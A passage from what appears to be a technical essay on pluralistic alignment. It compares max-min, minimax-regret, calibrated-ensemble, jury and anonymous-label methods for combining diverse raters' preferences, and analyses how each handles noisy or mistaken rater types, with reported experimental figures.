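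$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Their method assigns each rater to exactly one cluster and fits a reward model to each cluster. At every training step, it finds the cluster with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward. *MPO* (2025) describes this kind of training as unstable and expensive, because it balances competing goals and needs several reward models.

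In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min model wrote positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B and raters simulated by GPT-4, in three pairs of groups with different tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained model to the starting one.

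| Groups | Max-min | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A / 1B | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2A / 2B | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3A / 3B | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The max-min models beat the pooled models for the minority by 10 to 15 points when the pooled data had a 10:1 majority. But the raters behind the max-min models were evenly split, so the fairer comparison is the middle column, where the gain for group B was only 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. The clustering placed every simulated rater correctly, so the test doesn't cover cases where error is misclassified as taste.

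Chidambaram and colleagues combine their types by minimising the largest regret. A type's regret is the reward it loses because it gets the shared model instead of its own:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k],$$

where π_k is the model trained for type k. The practical version starts with equal weights on the types, trains briefly on the weighted labels, measures each type's regret, and then raises the weights of the types with the most. On the opinion-poll data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a pooled model and 3.54 for choosing among the types' models at random. On the personality data, the three figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26.

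These regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by the inferred types' own models. In the personality data, the method inferred four types where three were planted, so the two sets can't match one for one. The results show that the method protects the types it inferred, but whether it protects the simulated people depends on those types being right, which the researchers explicitly assume.

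### What a noise type does to each rule

Suppose there are two answers, a and b. Type 1 raters value a at 1 and b at 0, and type 2 raters value a at 0 and b at 1. A third type consists of careless raters, for whom the fitted model assigns both answers a value of −0.2. This example ignores the penalty for leaving the starting model. Let p be the probability that the language model gives answer a.

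The average rewards are p for type 1, 1 − p for type 2 and −0.2 for the noise type. The lowest reward is always −0.2, so every policy is equally good under the max-min rule. The regrets are 1 − p, p and 0. The largest regret is lowest at p = 0.5, so the regret rule gives an even mix, as it would without the noise type.

The −0.2 has no meaning on its own, because Bradley–Terry labels determine only reward differences and each type's zero is therefore arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't affect regret, but it can change the max-min policy completely.

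| Estimated rewards | Share of a, max-min | Share of a, smallest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Noise type at −0.2 for both answers | Any | 50% |
| Noise type at 1 for both answers | 50% | 50% |
| The same, with 0.5 added to type 1's rewards | 25% | 50% |
| Noise type at 0 for a and 4 for b | 50% | 20% |

In the third row, type 1 looks better off than it did before, so the max-min rule gives it less. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each type's reward. They could set the starting model's average reward to zero for every type, and the rule would then maximise the smallest improvement over that model. But in this example, any change that helps type 1 hurts type 2, so training would leave the model unchanged.

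The last row shows the weakness of the regret rule. If the careless raters gave few labels, a flexible reward model may fit accidents in those labels and estimate a large gap. Their regret is then 4p, and balancing it against type 1's regret of 1 − p gives p = 0.2. The rule also favours a type whose raters merely choose more consistently, because their estimated gaps are larger.

Neither rule takes account of how many raters belong to a type, so the noise type has the same effect whether it makes up 5% of raters or 0.1%. The average rule weights each type by its share of raters, so a small noise type does less damage. If type 1 makes up 60% of raters, type 2 makes up 35% and the noise type 5%, answer a's average lead is 0.25 without the false gap and 0.05 with it. But the average rule then always gives answer a, so type 2 never gets the answer it prefers.

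Suppose type 2 prefers b only because its raters haven't noticed that b recommends a dangerous dose. In the simplest case, both egalitarian rules would still give b half the time, because they protect a mistaken minority just as they protect one with unusual tastes.

### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models whose votes match those of the raters, without assigning raters to types. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should too. They measure error as the average squared gap between the two shares, and prove that an error of at most ε requires a number of models that grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

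Training adds one reward model at a time. Each new model learns to predict what the existing ensemble gets wrong, and the method then readjusts all the weights. Developers can train a language model on each reward model. With the resulting set, they can show users several answers, combine the answers into one, pick the model that best fits a user's stated preference, or draw a model at random according to the weights.

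On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that assigns 100% to one answer in each pair. That baseline is easy to beat, since predicting an even split does better whenever the true share is between 25% and 75%. If 70% of raters prefer A, for example, assigning 100% to A gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, while an even split gives 0.2² = 0.04. The members of each ensemble also ranked new answers differently, but because they were trained on one another's errors, the differences could come from noise as well as taste.

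Halpern and colleagues assume that every rater has a fixed preference for each pair, so they count errors as preferences. In the earlier population I, everybody chooses A with probability 0.7, while in population II, 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. For both populations, a calibrated ensemble gives 30% of the weight to models that favour B. Drawing a model at random then represents the minority in population II, but in population I it often gives people B although they all lean towards A. Similarly, if 30% of raters fail to notice a dangerous dose in an answer, models with 30% of the weight will favour that answer.

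The researchers suggest removing outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the population far more often than the best possible single model does. They prove that this can be done without much harm to calibration. But the test measures how unpopular a model's preferences are, so it would remove a rare taste and keep a common mistake. It may also remove very little. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters side with the majority, so the best single model disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. To count as an outlier, a model must have a disagreement rate above a chosen multiple of the best model's rate, plus a margin. With a multiple of three, that threshold is above 100%, so no model would be removed.

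### Juries of personal reward models

Freedman proposes leaving the language model unchanged and choosing among its candidate answers by a vote of personal reward models. Each reward model ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers keep the set of reward models current by recruiting new raters, fitting their weights on the existing features, and removing the oldest models.

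Doubling all of a juror's weights doesn't change their ranking, so careful and careless jurors get equal votes. This removes the confusion between consistency and strength of feeling, but it also gives a full vote to jurors who chose at random. Freedman's fitting method pulls uncertain weights towards zero, which makes them smaller without necessarily changing the ranking. Pulling them towards the population average, as a mixed-effects model does, would make a juror with uncertain weights vote more like everyone else.

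Random ballots do limited harm in a simple majority vote because, unlike shared mistakes, they tend to cancel out. Suppose 12 jurors prefer A, 8 prefer B, and 10 vote at random. A still wins 83% of the time, and B wins outright only 5% of the time.

Freedman proves a bound on how far the jury's tastes can be from the current population's. The bound is the sum of the average error in the jurors' estimated tastes, the error from sampling a limited number of people, and the drift in values since the jurors joined. A larger jury reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct poor estimates of individual tastes.

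Freedman's experiment simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with 20 comparisons each, and asked juries of 30 about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from a single century chose the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases. Mixed juries did so on only one of the three questions. So even with accurate estimates of taste, the choice of voting rule can decide the outcome when tastes differ widely.

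### Steering with anonymous labels

Kalra and colleagues propose a way to adapt a policy to one user after training on labels with no rater identities. They tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks. The method has three steps:

1. A network learns to summarise each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers, without using any preference labels.
2. For each labelled pair, the method subtracts the rejected behaviour's summary from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. The method keeps each direction and its opposite.
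3. A new user labels between 15 and 250 pairs, depending on the task. Directions that predict these choices well get more weight, and the weighted sum becomes the user's reward.

This seems to contradict the result that anonymous choices between two options can't identify the distribution of tastes, but the method never estimates that distribution. Its directions hardly depend on the crowd's labels at all. Write d for one difference between summaries. Principal component analysis uses only the covariance

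$$\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}]-\mathbb{E}[d]\,\mathbb{E}[d]^{\top}.$$

Reversing a label changes the sign of the difference d but leaves dd^⊤ unchanged, so the labels affect the directions only through the average difference, E[d]. If opposing tastes in the crowd are evenly balanced, that average is close to zero, and labels assigned by coin flip would have produced nearly the same directions. The crowd data show how behaviours differ, and almost all the information about taste comes from the user's own labels.

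This makes the method robust to errors in the crowd's labels but not to the user's own. Suppose one direction predicts each of a user's intended choices with 90% probability. If the user makes no slips, that direction gets a weight of 0.90 and its opposite gets 0.10. If 20% of the labels are slips, the weights are 0.79 and 0.21, so the reward is weaker but still favours the same behaviour. If the user consistently misjudges which behaviour is safer, the reward favours the less safe one.

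In the kitchen tasks, each simulated user wanted the robot to do one particular job. The table shows the percentage of users' choices that each reward predicted, and then how often a robot trained on that reward did the right job.

| Possible jobs | Pooled reward | Anonymous labels | Labels with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% / 27% | 90% / 33% | 100% / 83% |
| 3 | 53% / 18% | 83% / 24% | 84% / 80% |
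| 4 | 55% / 0% | 72% / 5% | 78% / 66% |

With three possible jobs, the two personalised versions predicted choices about equally well, but the robot succeeded 24% of the time with one and 80% with the other. Accuracy on recorded pairs is therefore a poor guide to what a trained policy will do, because training pushes the policy toward whatever earns a high reward, including behaviour unlike anything in the labelled pairs.

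### Which mistake is worse?

Developers can easily overlook the erasure of a real taste. When Chakraborty and colleagues changed the ratio of majority to minority raters from 1:1 to 10:1, a pooled reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70% to 42%, while its accuracy on the majority rose from 67% to 72%. A developer who tested it on users in the same 10:1 ratio would see 69% accuracy overall and might not suspect a problem. The loss also affects the same people every time they use the system, which is the strongest reason to keep a doubtful rater type.

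Training a model on raters' errors can hurt people who never made those errors, because everybody shares a single model. It can also hurt the raters who did make them. The rater who missed the dangerous dose doesn't want it, so a model that follows her labels fails her by her own standards. Personalisation carries a related risk even when the tastes are real. Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that it may narrow what users see and reinforce the views they already hold.

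The balance depends on what the disagreement is about. Suppose a fitted type reflects a real taste with probability q, erasing a real taste costs T, and giving an error a vote costs E. Keeping the type has the lower expected cost when

$$q>\frac{E}{E+T}.$$

If the disagreement is over the tone of a wedding toast, E is small. If T is nine times as large, a developer should keep the type even if it has only a 10% chance of being real. For drug doses, E may be nine times as large as T, and then the developer should keep the type only if it has at least a 90% chance of being real.

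Developers could first check the candidate answers for dangerous doses, then use the types only to pick among the answers that pass. That way, they don't have to make the same choice for a whole type.
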